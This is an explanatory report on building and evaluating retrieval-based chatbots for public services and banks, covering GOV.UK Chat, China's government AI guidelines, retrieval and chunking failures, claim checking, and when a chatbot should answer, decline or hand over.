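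An incomplete answer can cost someone money even if every sentence in it is true. A new mother might ask, "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" If the reply explains one kind of support correctly but omits another, she may never claim the second. In other cases, the missing part is an exception that reverses the answer for her. A government testing a chatbot should therefore record what each partial answer left out, because omitting an exception can amount to a wrongful refusal, which is more serious than omitting a link to a helpful page.

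In its first pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how the user had phrased the question. GDS then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may come from different sets of questions, but it is closer to a user's experience than the 90% alone.

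The average answer took 10.7 seconds. Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. GDS plans to start showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest by March 2027. It would have to redesign some of its guardrails for this, because a check on a complete draft comes too late if the user has already read the first half.

During the pilots, GDS recorded 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and its guardrails stopped all of them. That is a good result, although the count would not include a successful attempt that nobody noticed. It also has little to do with ordinary false answers, which chatbots can give without being tricked, as the MyCity chatbot did when it gave illegal advice about tips.

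GDS also reports that 73% of users surveyed in the app pilot found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey had only 45 responses, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. The accuracy review, which covered the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the pilot, is much stronger evidence.

### After the launch

GDS opened GOV.UK Chat to the app's users on 26 March 2026 but did not officially announce it until 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at the time and that they have to opt in to use the chatbot. Early users may therefore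 be more comfortable with AI than later ones.

GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the app prepares users for the chatbot. It uses three opening screens to explain what the chatbot is for, warn that AI can make mistakes and set out how GDS uses the conversation data. Every answer links to the guidance behind it. A user who follows these links can catch a misquoted deadline, but she is less likely to notice a benefit that the answer did not mention, because she would have no reason to look for it.

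Users told GDS that GOV.UK Chat felt more capable than they had expected from a government, which could lead people to trust it with questions it cannot settle. The chatbot explains published guidance and is not meant to give advice. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the chatbot could not connect them. Such an adviser may be the only reliable source for someone whose eligibility depends on an unusual detail.

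GDS reports that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants. The Canadian auditors found the opposite for the old Charlie. The comparison matters because many people will ask a general assistant anyway, and a government chatbot that performs worse gives official authority to worse answers. Outsiders can test such assistants with CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of questions about British government services.

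### China's guidelines for government models

In October 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and the state planning agency issued general expectations for government offices that use language models. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) covers 13 uses, from answering the public's questions to drafting documents and predicting disasters. It describes itself as a basic reference, so it leaves many details to the offices.

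The guidelines give models a "supportive" role. This is easy to understand in an office, where a model can draft a reply or check a form while an official makes the decision. The distinction between supporting and deciding is weaker in a public chat window. If a chatbot tells someone that she does not qualify and she goes away, it has in practice decided her case, though no official has refused her.

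Offices must display prominent warnings about the service's limitations and label the model's output. For services to the public, they must also have a system for reviewing content. The guidelines list three measures, and offices should choose among them according to the use and their technical capabilities.

Manual review, in which a person checks the chatbot's answers, is the most direct protection when it happens before the user sees the reply, but it is expensive. The Canadian tax chatbot received about 9,800 questions a day during the 2026 tax season. At two minutes each, checking every answer would take more than 320 hours a day, or over 40 full-time reviewers, and users would have to wait. It is more realistic to review answers about eligibility and deadlines first and sample the rest afterwards.

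Real-time control of generated content works like the guardrails in the bank's chatbot. It can stop a reply that falls outside the office's responsibilities, but it will miss a plausible error about a benefit unless it can check the reply against the correct rule.

To cross-check a reply, the system can have a second model answer the same question independently and hold back the reply if the two answers differ. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. They will also disagree on at least 18%, and someone has to handle those cases. But the errors are often related. Two models that use the same outdated page may well give the same wrong deadline, so cross-checking protects better against invented answers than against mistakes in the source.

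The guidelines also require testing before launch, accuracy monitoring during use, up-to-date source material and regular log audits. Offices need rules for which questions a model should refuse, and these rules affect political neutrality as well as accuracy. County governments and those below them should generally share the systems of higher levels of government instead of building their own. Sharing saves money and may give small offices a better chatbot, but an error in a shared system can reach many more people.

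New York's chatbot also had visible warnings, but they did not make its answers lawful. The Chinese guidelines also call for checks on the content itself, but they set no minimum accuracy and do not specify when an office must take a failing chatbot offline. They call for service agreements that specify the rights and responsibilities of both sides. That agreement and other law would determine what an office owes someone who missed a benefit because of a false answer.

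## Tying answers to approved sources

The beauty clinic in the Hamm case said its chatbot drew only on the clinic's own pages, and New York promised answers from more than 2,000 official pages. Both chatbots still gave false answers. Retrieval-augmented generation has several steps, and most of them can go wrong before the model starts writing. The model can also misreport a correct passage.

Retrieval is still usually a better choice than fine-tuning (training the model further on the organisation's documents). In *从人工窗口到智能问答* (roughly, "From service counters to intelligent question answering"), Chen and Yu compared the two on questions about government services. The fine-tuned model's wording came closest to the reference answers, but it hallucinated more than the original model. Retrieval produced fewer contradictions at about a fifth of the cost. Chen and Yu give no error rates, but ByteDance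 had a similar experience when its model learned to imitate expert replies.

### The steps and their usual faults

| Step | What happens | Typical fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and date | Staff select the documents and record how long each is valid | An expired page stays in the collection | The chatbot quotes last year's fee and links to a real page |
| Split | Software cuts each document into passages | A condition ends up in a different passage from its rule | The reply gives the rule without the exception |
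| Index | Software stores the passages in searchable form | Two conflicting documents both go in | Two customers get different answers to the same question |
| Retrieve | Software finds the passages closest to the question | It misses the right page | The reply deals with a neighbouring subject |
| Rank | Software puts the best passages first and drops the rest | A general page pushes out the specific one | The reply fits most customers but not this one |
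| Write | The model drafts an answer | It misreads a correct passage | "Most" becomes "all" |
| Cite | The system adds links to its sources | The linked page does not support the sentence | The customer opens the link and cannot find the claim |

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but its chatbot uses only about 100,000, according to a public record from DSIT, Britain's technology department. Filters remove documents that are likely to contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot. Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the chatbot's index.

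This keeps the index consistent with the website, but it does not help if nobody has updated the page. Each document therefore needs an owner and a review date, after which the software stops using it until someone confirms it is still correct. *AI-Voyager* (2026), which describes a system for examining the rules that govern AI, adds a record of which document versions went into each index. A bank could then find out months later which text its chatbot had used to tell a customer about a deadline.

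Dates matter because a model may not detect that a page is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answers in passages with plausible false ones. The three small models tested had instructions to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. They replied to at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but to 41.6% when a passage contained the false answer, and 63% of those replies repeated it. Larger models may do better with well-known facts, but a fee that the bank changed last week will not be in any model's training data.

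Two approved documents can also contradict each other. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) examined the written rules of a US police department, which had about 84 documents with nearly 20,000 sections. One rule required a two-hour refresher course every year, and another required four hours. A chatbot that retrieves only one of these rules will state it without mentioning the conflict, and a slightly different question may lead it to retrieve the other.

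Software finds only some of these conflicts. The researchers' more thorough system recognised 88.5% of known conflicts when it was given both rules, but caught 61.5% when it had to find the pair itself. A cheaper method that relied on similar wording caught between 42% and 46%. These percentages are rough because there were only 26 known conflicts. Contradictory rules may be worded quite differently. For example, one stated that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, while another required a uniform for extra-duty jobs. The cheaper method covered almost the whole library in five minutes for $13, so a deployer can repeat it after every revision, but staff who know the rules still have to look for the conflicts it misses.

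### How a benefit rule loses its exception

Suppose the official page for an invented childcare grant contains these three sentences:

> You must work at least 16 hours a week to get the grant. If you have a partner, you must both work at least 16 hours. This does not apply to anyone who receives a carer's benefit.

The software splits every page after a fixed number of words, in this case just before the last sentence. Passage A contains the 16-hour rule. Passage B starts with "This does not apply to anyone who receives a carer's benefit" and then covers payment dates.

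A mother asks, "I work 10 hours a week. Can I get the childcare grant?" She receives a carer's benefit but does not mention it because she does not know it matters. The search ranks Passage A first because it mentions the grant and working hours, and leaves out Passage B, which mentions neither. The chatbot replies, "No, you must work at least 16 hours a week," and links to the correct page.

The answer is wrong because the hours rule does not cover her. But passage A supports every word of it, so a guardrail that compares the answer with the passage would let it through. She does not submit an application, and the office never learns of the mistake. If the model had been given the exception, the chatbot could have asked whether she receives a carer's benefit.

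*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) shows the same fault with a real law. Section 112 of the German Civil Code lets a minor who has permission to run a business make the contracts that the business needs. The next sentence excludes contracts that require a family court's approval. One of the tested methods, which used a language model to choose where to cut the text, separated these two sentences.

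The researchers compared 21 ways of preparing the Code for search, using 525 questions from people without legal training. Splitting the text by its sections and subsections found the relevant law most often. Splitting it into fixed-length pieces or letting a language model choose where to split it did worst.

A deployer should therefore split pages at their headings. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that GOV.UK Chat does this and also gives the model the headings above each passage. A deployer can also have the software search short passages but give the model the whole section around the best match, which would have been enough for the childcare grant. An exception on a different page is harder to include because the software has to follow the reference to it, which none of the methods in the German study did.

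### Finding, reading and citing the right passage

The software indexes each passage with an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the customer's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. This lets it match "money back" with "refund", but a passage can be similar in meaning to the question without answering it.

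In the German study, even the best search method's top ten sections included only 47% of the relevant ones on average. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the search placed the right passage in the top five for 91% of answerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The questions probably explain much of the difference. A language model wrote the Minecraft questions from the passages themselves, while the German ones described everyday problems, such as a landlord who had not returned a deposit. A deployer should test the search with customers' own words, separately from the answers, because even a good model can't use a page that the search fails to find.

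The system then ranks the retrieved passages to select which ones to give the model. For GOV.UK Chat, content specialists helped assign a weight to each document type so that current and relevant guidance ranks above other pages on the same subject.

Even with the right passage, a model may make a rule sound stricter or more certain than it is. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models with material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. According to the material, most university programmes require a score of 6.5 in an English test, but the answer gave 6.5 as "the score needed". An applicant with 6.0 might then give up on programmes that would accept her. These errors are hard to spot. When the models were told to use only the material, one model judge found unsupported additions in 2% and 8% of the parts that the material covered. A stronger judge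 found them in 17% and 19% of the same parts.

To cite its sources, a chatbot needs a stored record of where each passage came from. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax documents that stores the source, page range and section title with every passage. The software can then build links from this record, whereas a model that writes web addresses may invent them. GDS found that users of GOV.UK Chat appreciated being able to check answers at the source, though this is weaker evidence than a count of how many did so.

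### When retrieval encourages an answer

A model should decline if its passages do not answer the question, but retrieval can make it less likely to do so. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two US universities, compared how often models declined with and without retrieved text:

| | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
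| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is welcome, because the retrieved text let the models answer some questions they could not answer before. To separate these answers from guesses, the researchers called a context "sufficient" if it contained enough information for a plausible answer. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. The researchers suggest that having any text made the models more confident. A passage on the right subject also supplies names and numbers that make a wrong answer plausible, as when a bank's search returns the credit card deadline for a question about a debit card.

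All three models are now old, and newer tests give a more mixed picture. Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models 300 questions about Minecraft features that the game's documentation did not yet cover when the researchers saved its pages. The models correctly responded that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. When they could request up to two more searches, the figure fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that, with retrieval, two recent Qwen models declined 75% and 50% of questions about research papers, compared with 23% and 4% without it.

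These results conflict with Google's less than they seem to, because Joren and colleagues counted refusals across all questions, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only where declining was correct. One search may help a model detect that information is missing, and further searches may then make the gap harder to detect by adding related text. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly linked to how often it declined correctly, so a deployer cannot assume that a newer model solves the problem.

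Some models also treated an item's absence from the documents as proof that it did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which was too new to appear in the documents, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game". A bank's chatbot could make the same mistake by telling a customer that a fee introduced last week does not exist.

The simplest remedy is an explicit instruction. Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question it did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from making unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts to making none, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 90% to 6%. The test had only 30 cases, and Setiawan found that such an instruction gives much less protection when the source page is wrong.

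### Checking the draft claim by claim

After the model writes a draft, a guardrail can split it into claims and compare each one with the passages. Suppose the draft about the childcare grant reads, "You can apply online. We will pay you within five days. Let me know if you need more help." The first two sentences are claims. The third is a polite offer, which a crude checker may flag because no document contains it.

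If the passages support the statement about online applications but do not mention five days, the system can delete the second sentence. If they give a different period, it can rewrite the sentence and check it again. If the mother had asked when she would be paid and the passages did not cover that, the system should have withheld the draft and told her it could not find the answer, or handed the conversation to staff. Deleting text can make an answer worse, as when removing an unsupported condition from "You qualify if you live with your child" leaves "You qualify".

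Ordinary program code can do part of this work. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, give the example of a model that copies a total of €1,234.56 as €1,243.56. Code that searches the source for the exact figure will catch the error, while a language model may miss it. Language models are much better at checking free text. On 2,700 answers from older models, two model judges ranked a hallucinated answer as riskier than a clean one about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the code. Simply averaging the two scores brought no improvement, so it makes more sense to use code for amounts and dates and a model for the rest.

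Neither method would have caught the wrong answer the mother got about her hours, because both would have checked it against the passage that lacked the exception.

### Five designs for an Indian consumer chatbot

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot that helps people in India with consumer complaints. All five used retrieval and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A second language model played the customer, working from summaries of 30 earlier chats.

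| Design | How it works | Model calls per reply | Hallucinations per turn | Chats with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Rewrites the question, then answers from the passages | 2 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Prompt-engineered | Adds instructions to stay within the passages | 2 | 0.77 | 63% |
| FactChecker | Splits the draft into claims, checks each and revises | 4 | 0.59 | 50% |
| EditorBot | Has the model criticise and revise its whole draft | 3 | 0.45 | 57% |
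| AgentBot | Divides the work between a "receptionist", "paralegal", "lawyer" and "drafter" | 3 | 0.42 | 47% |

AgentBot roughly halved the number of hallucinations per turn, but nearly half of its chats still contained at least one. Checking individual claims took the most model calls, yet ranked only third by hallucinations per turn and second by share of chats with a hallucination. Stricter instructions made little difference, although they had worked well with the same model in Mohammadi's test. Conversations over several turns may be harder than single questions with hand-picked material.

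The ranking is less certain than the decimals make it look. Each design was tested in 30 chats, and the difference between Vanilla and AgentBot is four chats. A language-model detector counted the hallucinations, and when people checked its flags on earlier chats, only about 54% were correct. It flagged an email address that the user had supplied and missed a false street address for an Air India office. If it flags one writing style more readily than another, the true order of the designs could be different.

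The detector also processed 2.52 times as many tokens per chat as the Vanilla chatbot, so it suits audits of past conversations better than live checks.

### Error messages that become stories

The model's input can contain text that nobody meant to be a source. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. Each continued for some time while every automatic check passed. In four, the user received made-up information.

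In one case, a malformed character in some web text made a request fail, and a logging mistake saved the error message where the program expected summaries of the user's notes. The next model call was supposed to find themes in the notes but received only error messages. It produced an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant delivered this to the user as routine news. The most important repair was a single operator in the code that kept error messages out of the data.

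In another case, a system alert stayed in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant treated the alert as a task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

A service chatbot could fail in the same way. If a bank's search fails and returns "503 Service Unavailable", the model might tell a customer that the disputes department has closed. The software should catch the error before the model sees it and print a fixed message, such as "I can't look this up at the moment." It also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that could not run. In Wu's system, diagnostic tools that lacked permission returned empty results, which looked normal and helped to hide a failed backup for 60 days. Old messages can also make answers less accurate. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that they will get more accurate answers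 if they clear the chat before starting a new subject.

In Wu's study, people reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu left out any failure that a test caught at once. Wu studied one unusual system and classified the failures without independent reviewers, so a bank should not expect the same percentages. Its staff should still regularly read what customers receive.

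### Approved, pre-written answers

The surest way to keep a chatbot from inventing sentences is to have staff write the answers. The language model only identifies the customer's question, and the software displays the approved text. Lawyers can read every answer in advance, which was the main advantage of the old keyword bots, but the model can handle far more wordings of a question than those bots could. Correcting an answer once also corrects it for every customer, though the model can still select the wrong text.

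Writing and approving answers in advance takes a lot of staff time. If a bank writes 400 answers and spends two hours drafting and approving each one, it needs 800 hours before launch. Checking each answer for 15 minutes every quarter adds 400 hours a year. Personal circumstances multiply the work, since a benefit with five yes-or-no conditions has 32 possible combinations.

Customers are also worse off when no approved answer fits, as the audit of Canada's scripted tax chatbot showed. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes to GOV.UK Chat that target particular questions, because every improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. The same objection would apply to writing an answer for every question.

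Free generation covers far more questions with less writing, but nobody can approve the replies in advance. The deployer instead pays for extra model calls and for staff to review conversations, and it bears the consequences of errors that get through.

Many deployers can use approved text for some answers and let the model write the rest from retrieved passages. Approved text suits dispute deadlines, fees and emergency advice, where a wrong word can do serious harm. For the bank in the earlier example, whose errors about disputes cost customers £8,000 a month, writing the dispute answers would take a few days and be well worth it. The software must show approved text unchanged, because a model can drop a condition when it paraphrases.

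### Claims of "zero hallucination"

A vendor can truthfully promise zero invented sentences if its system prints only approved text. The promise is much harder to keep when a model writes the answers. Răduță and colleagues cite a Stanford study of legal research tools that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. The tools still made up citations and misstated court rulings.

Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, which sells such systems, and they redefine the phrase "zero hallucination". They accept that any language model can hallucinate, but promise a system that will not let a hallucination reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". The system has six layers of protection, including approved sources, checks on each answer and monitoring after launch. Extra layers help much less if they all rely on the same expired page, as with cross-checking between two models.

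In the company's own test, almost one in four answers still contained a hallucination after filtering. At the start, 65.1% of answers were free of hallucinations. The researchers then withheld the half with the least support in the sources, and 76.0% of the remaining answers were free of hallucinations. They tested a simplified version of one check on answers from old models, and the full product may do better. But they have not tested all six layers together, and the insurance company in their case study is invented.

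*About GOV.UK Chat* makes the more defensible claim that the service is "designed to minimise the risk of hallucinations". A buyer who is promised more should ask how many questions the system declined during the vendor's test, because a system can avoid hallucinations entirely by declining every question.

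## Deciding when to answer, decline or hand over

A chatbot that declines every question helps nobody, so the deployer has to decide how likely to be correct an answer must be before a customer sees it. That depends on how useful a correct answer would be and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a draft answer is right. Compared with handing the conversation to a member of staff, a right answer gains b and a wrong one loses c. On average, answering gains

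p × b − (1 − p) × c

Handing over gains nothing, because it is the baseline. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p > c / (b + c)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Kalai and colleagues propose a benchmark penalty of t/(1−t), which is the same rule with b set to one point.

In two invented cases at the bank, a handover costs £4 in staff time. A right answer from the chatbot saves that money, so b = £4. A wrong answer about opening hours costs £10, made up of £5 for the customer's wasted trip and £5 for dealing with her complaint. The bank has still saved the £4, so c = £6 and the threshold is 6/(4 + 6) = 60%. A wrong answer about a dispute deadline costs £400, so c = £396 and the threshold is 396/(4 + 396) = 99%.

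These sums include the customer's loss. A bank that counted only its own costs would set a much lower threshold for disputes, because it loses nothing when a customer never discovers the mistake.

A single threshold for opening hours and disputes would be wrong for at least one of them. Giving an answer that is 90% likely to be right gains £3 on average if the question is about opening hours, but loses £36 if it is about a dispute. With 1,000 such questions of each kind a month, a 60% threshold for both gains £3,000 on opening hours and loses £36,000 on disputes. A 99% threshold avoids that loss but sends all 2,000 conversations to staff, including 1,000 about opening hours that the chatbot should have answered. The software therefore has to sort questions by subject before applying a threshold, and a message that covers both subjects should get the stricter one.

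The calculation also assumes that staff are always right. If they are wrong about 5% of disputes, a handover is worth less and the threshold falls from 99% to 94%. Given the audit of Canada's tax helpline, it would be unwise to assume staff accuracy without measuring it.

### Where the probability comes from

The easiest method is to write the threshold into the system prompt and let the model apply it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which scores models by such a rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to decline but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

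Changing the stated threshold barely affects how often small models decline to answer. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. An extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models do somewhat better. In a test by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. At 75% and 90%, however, they scored below a program that always declines.

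It is safer to have software outside the model compare a probability with the threshold. There are several places to get one.

The model can state its confidence along with each answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NOVA* on four small open models using retrieval. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. Adding irrelevant passages to the correct one made the models more confident. Adding a passage that contradicted the correct one left their confidence about the same but made it a much worse guide to accuracy. A bank could cause the same problem by leaving last year's fee page among the documents its chatbot searches.

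The software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This might have exposed the New York chatbot's changing replies, but like cross-checking between two models, it does little to catch errors that come from an expired page. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *UtilityBench* that agreement among five answers was of little or no use with two small models, while the models' stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens both helped.

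Retrieval scores measure how closely the retrieved passages match the question. A low score is a good reason to decline, but a high score is a poor reason to answer, because a passage can match the question closely without containing the answer. For 71% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions that Thakur and colleagues wrote, the search returned a passage that was about the situation in the question but did not contain the answer.

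Finally, a checker trained on examples that staff have marked can read the question, the passages and the draft, and estimate how likely the draft is to be right. A cheaper variant asks the model in a new chat whether its answer was correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the estimate. Moon adjusted this probability using marked answers and compared it with the threshold outside the model. This worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but worse at 75% when the marked answers came from a different set of trivia questions.

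Deployers need to test any of these signals before they can treat it as a probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers that score 90% are right. To check this, staff mark a sample of past answers as right or wrong, group them by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. If 200 answers score 95% on average but only 160 are right, the software should treat a score of 95% as 80%. Expected calibration error, the measure Liu and colleagues use, is the average gap between score and accuracy over ten groups, weighted by the number of answers in each.

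A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help staff decide which answers to hold back. This happens if a chatbot is right 80% of the time and every answer scores 80%. Staff should also check that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. For disputes they need a large sample, because a chatbot with 97% accuracy will answer 50 test questions without an error about one time in five.

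### Guaranteeing an error rate

Some methods promise an upper limit on errors among the answers that customers receive. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, makes use of the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. The deployer sets an error budget, and the system then works through these steps for each question:

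1. The model writes an answer, with the usual randomness in picking tokens.
2. An automatic checker marks the answer as valid or invalid.
3. The software calculates the share of invalid answers so far and a margin for chance. After n answers, the margin is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted risk of a wrong verdict.
4. If the share plus the margin is within the budget, the model writes one more answer and the customer receives it. If the share minus the margin is over the budget, the system declines. Otherwise it goes back to step 1, and it declines if it runs out of attempts.

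The margin shrinks as the answers accumulate. It also accounts for the software checking the results after every answer, which would otherwise give it many chances to stop when the results happened to look good.

With δ at 5%, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that a new answer to this question is no more likely to be invalid than the budget allows. The guarantee holds only if the model generates each answer independently and the checker is right. The checker is the weak point, as Mohandas partly acknowledges. If the checker compared drafts with the childcare passage that lacks the exception, the system would certify the wrong answers.

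Mohandas tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B with a budget of 40% and at most 40 answers per question. All of the easy questions passed, as did half of the medium ones. None of the hard ones passed, which included questions about future events. According to the checker, none of the answers returned to the user was invalid.

No bank could accept a 40% error budget, and a strict one takes far too many answers to certify. By the paper's formula, certifying a 1% budget takes about 32,000 consecutive valid answers to a single customer's question. Even a 40% budget takes at least 17, yet Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 for the easy questions, so the experiment does not match the formula.

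A cheaper approach is to have staff mark answers to a sample of questions in advance and use the results to choose a cut-off score. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example in which the deployer chooses among ten cut-offs and wants 90% confidence that no more than 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. This takes at least 44 accepted answers, all of them correct. For a 1% limit, the same calculation gives 459 answers, which would take one person about a week to mark at five minutes each. The limit applies to the accepted answers as a group, so some may still be much less than 99% likely to be right.

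This guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the marked ones. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, chose cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Continually adjusting the cut-off reduced the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4% when the questions changed gradually, but it did not help with abrupt changes like these. It also requires someone to keep marking new answers.

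The questions a bank's customers ask might change suddenly when it launches a new card, or when a wave of fraud brings in thousands of customers with the same unusual problem. A change to the dispute deadline would be worse, because answers that staff had marked as right would become wrong. The method in the Mohandas paper does not depend on past questions, but its checker would still need the new rule. After a rule change, the bank should show only approved text on that subject until staff have marked a new sample.

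Kotte also gives a formula for the smallest share of questions a system must decline if it is to meet its target error rate. If a chatbot is wrong about 10% of disputes and the target is 1%, it has to decline at least (10% − 1%)/(100% − 1%), or about 9%, even if every answer it withholds is wrong. In practice the share is higher, because a chatbot relying on a real score also withholds some right answers. A deployer can calculate this minimum before buying anything, and may find that meeting the target would leave too few answers for the chatbot to be worthwhile.

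### Whether systems decline when the documents lack the answer

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built a free tool called KnowOrNot to test whether a chatbot declines when it lacks the information to answer. A language model breaks official documents into single facts and writes one question about each (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025, *Know Or Not*). Software then removes overlapping questions, so that each remaining question can be answered from only one entry in the collection. The tool hides that entry and asks the chatbot the question. The chatbot should always decline, so nobody has to check its answers against the documents to find out whether it behaved correctly.

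The researchers tried the tool on 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024:

| Instruction to the model | Material supplied | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cite sources and indicate if nothing relevant is found | None | 1.8% |
| Same | Everything except the hidden entry | 26.6% |
| Same | The five closest entries | 40.2% |
| Use only the material and decline if it lacks the answer | Everything except the hidden entry | 49.2% |
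| Same | The five closest entries | 60.7% |

The stricter instruction and supplying less material both helped. In the best setup, the model declined about 61 of every 100 questions, answered 13 at least partly correctly and gave mostly incorrect answers to the other 26. Foo and colleagues also tried using a Gemini model with web search to catch bad answers, but it accepted 59% of the mostly incorrect ones as factual.

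Models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. At China Mobile, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, tested 13 models on questions based on the logs of working systems. In 227 cases the documents did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 42.7% of these, the best result, and a Qwen3 model declined 6.6%, the worst. Instructions on how to handle missing information made a significant difference for only two of the 13 models. Abstention rates were also low in CitizenQuery-UK. A deployer should therefore expect a model to answer at least half of the questions it ought to decline, unless a test on the deployer's own documents gives a better result.

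A model that answers more questions correctly can be worse at declining those it should not answer. Half of the 15,000 questions in the benchmark by Lei and colleagues have no proper answer, for example because information is missing or the question contradicts itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Switching on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before replying, also led to more correct answers and fewer proper refusals in all four models tested.

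Miao and colleagues found the opposite when models answered from documents. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model declined unanswerable questions 18 percentage points more often than the standard version. Deployers who can choose between the two modes should test both.

Lei and colleagues asked four models to weigh the risk of each question before answering, with mixed results. The deployer should therefore specify how serious different errors are and not leave the model to estimate this.

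### Asking, answering in part and handing over

Of the ways a chatbot can avoid answering, a flat refusal is often the least helpful. A customer who asks, "Can I still dispute this card payment?" has the missing facts herself. The chatbot can ask whether she paid by debit or credit card and when she received the statement, and her reply may raise the answer above the 99% threshold.

*PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that can answer, ask the user for more information, or decline. When it declines, it tells users whether its documents omit the subject entirely or only lack a detail that the user could not supply either. A customer who learns that the bank's pages don't cover her type of card, for example, knows that rephrasing her question won't help. The system also keeps a record of the details users have already given.

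A clarifying question is useful only if the reply could change the answer. It should list the possibilities, so that someone like the mother who asked about the childcare grant can pick out her carer's benefit. The question should come at the top of the message, where users can see it without scrolling.

A partial answer gives what the documents support and identifies what is missing: "You can dispute the payment in the app. I can't confirm your deadline." It goes wrong when the chatbot declines and then answers anyway, as in "I can't confirm your deadline, but it is usually 120 days," because the customer will remember the 120 days. *MARO* (2026), a study of questions about Korean policy reports, puts such hedged replies in a separate category. For a dispute deadline, a deployer should count hedged replies as answers and apply the 99% threshold.

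A link to a web page is easy to provide and works well for questions about opening hours. It is less useful for disputes if the page lists four deadlines and the customer cannot tell which one applies to her.

In a handover, the member of staff should receive the whole conversation, the passages that the search found and the reason the chatbot did not answer. They should also receive the time of the customer's first message, because it can prove that she reported an error before the deadline. If the file includes the rejected draft, the draft needs a clear label, because a busy employee might read it out. The customer should get a case number and an honest estimate of the wait. Over time, the deployer can also learn from the recorded reasons which documents are missing.

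### Too many handovers, and nobody to take them

If the bank's chatbot answered 88% of 20,000 questions a month, the rate GOV.UK Chat achieves within its scope, and handed over the rest, staff would take 2,400 conversations at a cost of £9,600. At 70%, they would take 6,000 for £24,000, and probably not have time for them all. Customers with urgent disputes would then wait behind people asking about opening hours. (Chinese rules also limit how many legitimate test questions a model may refuse.)

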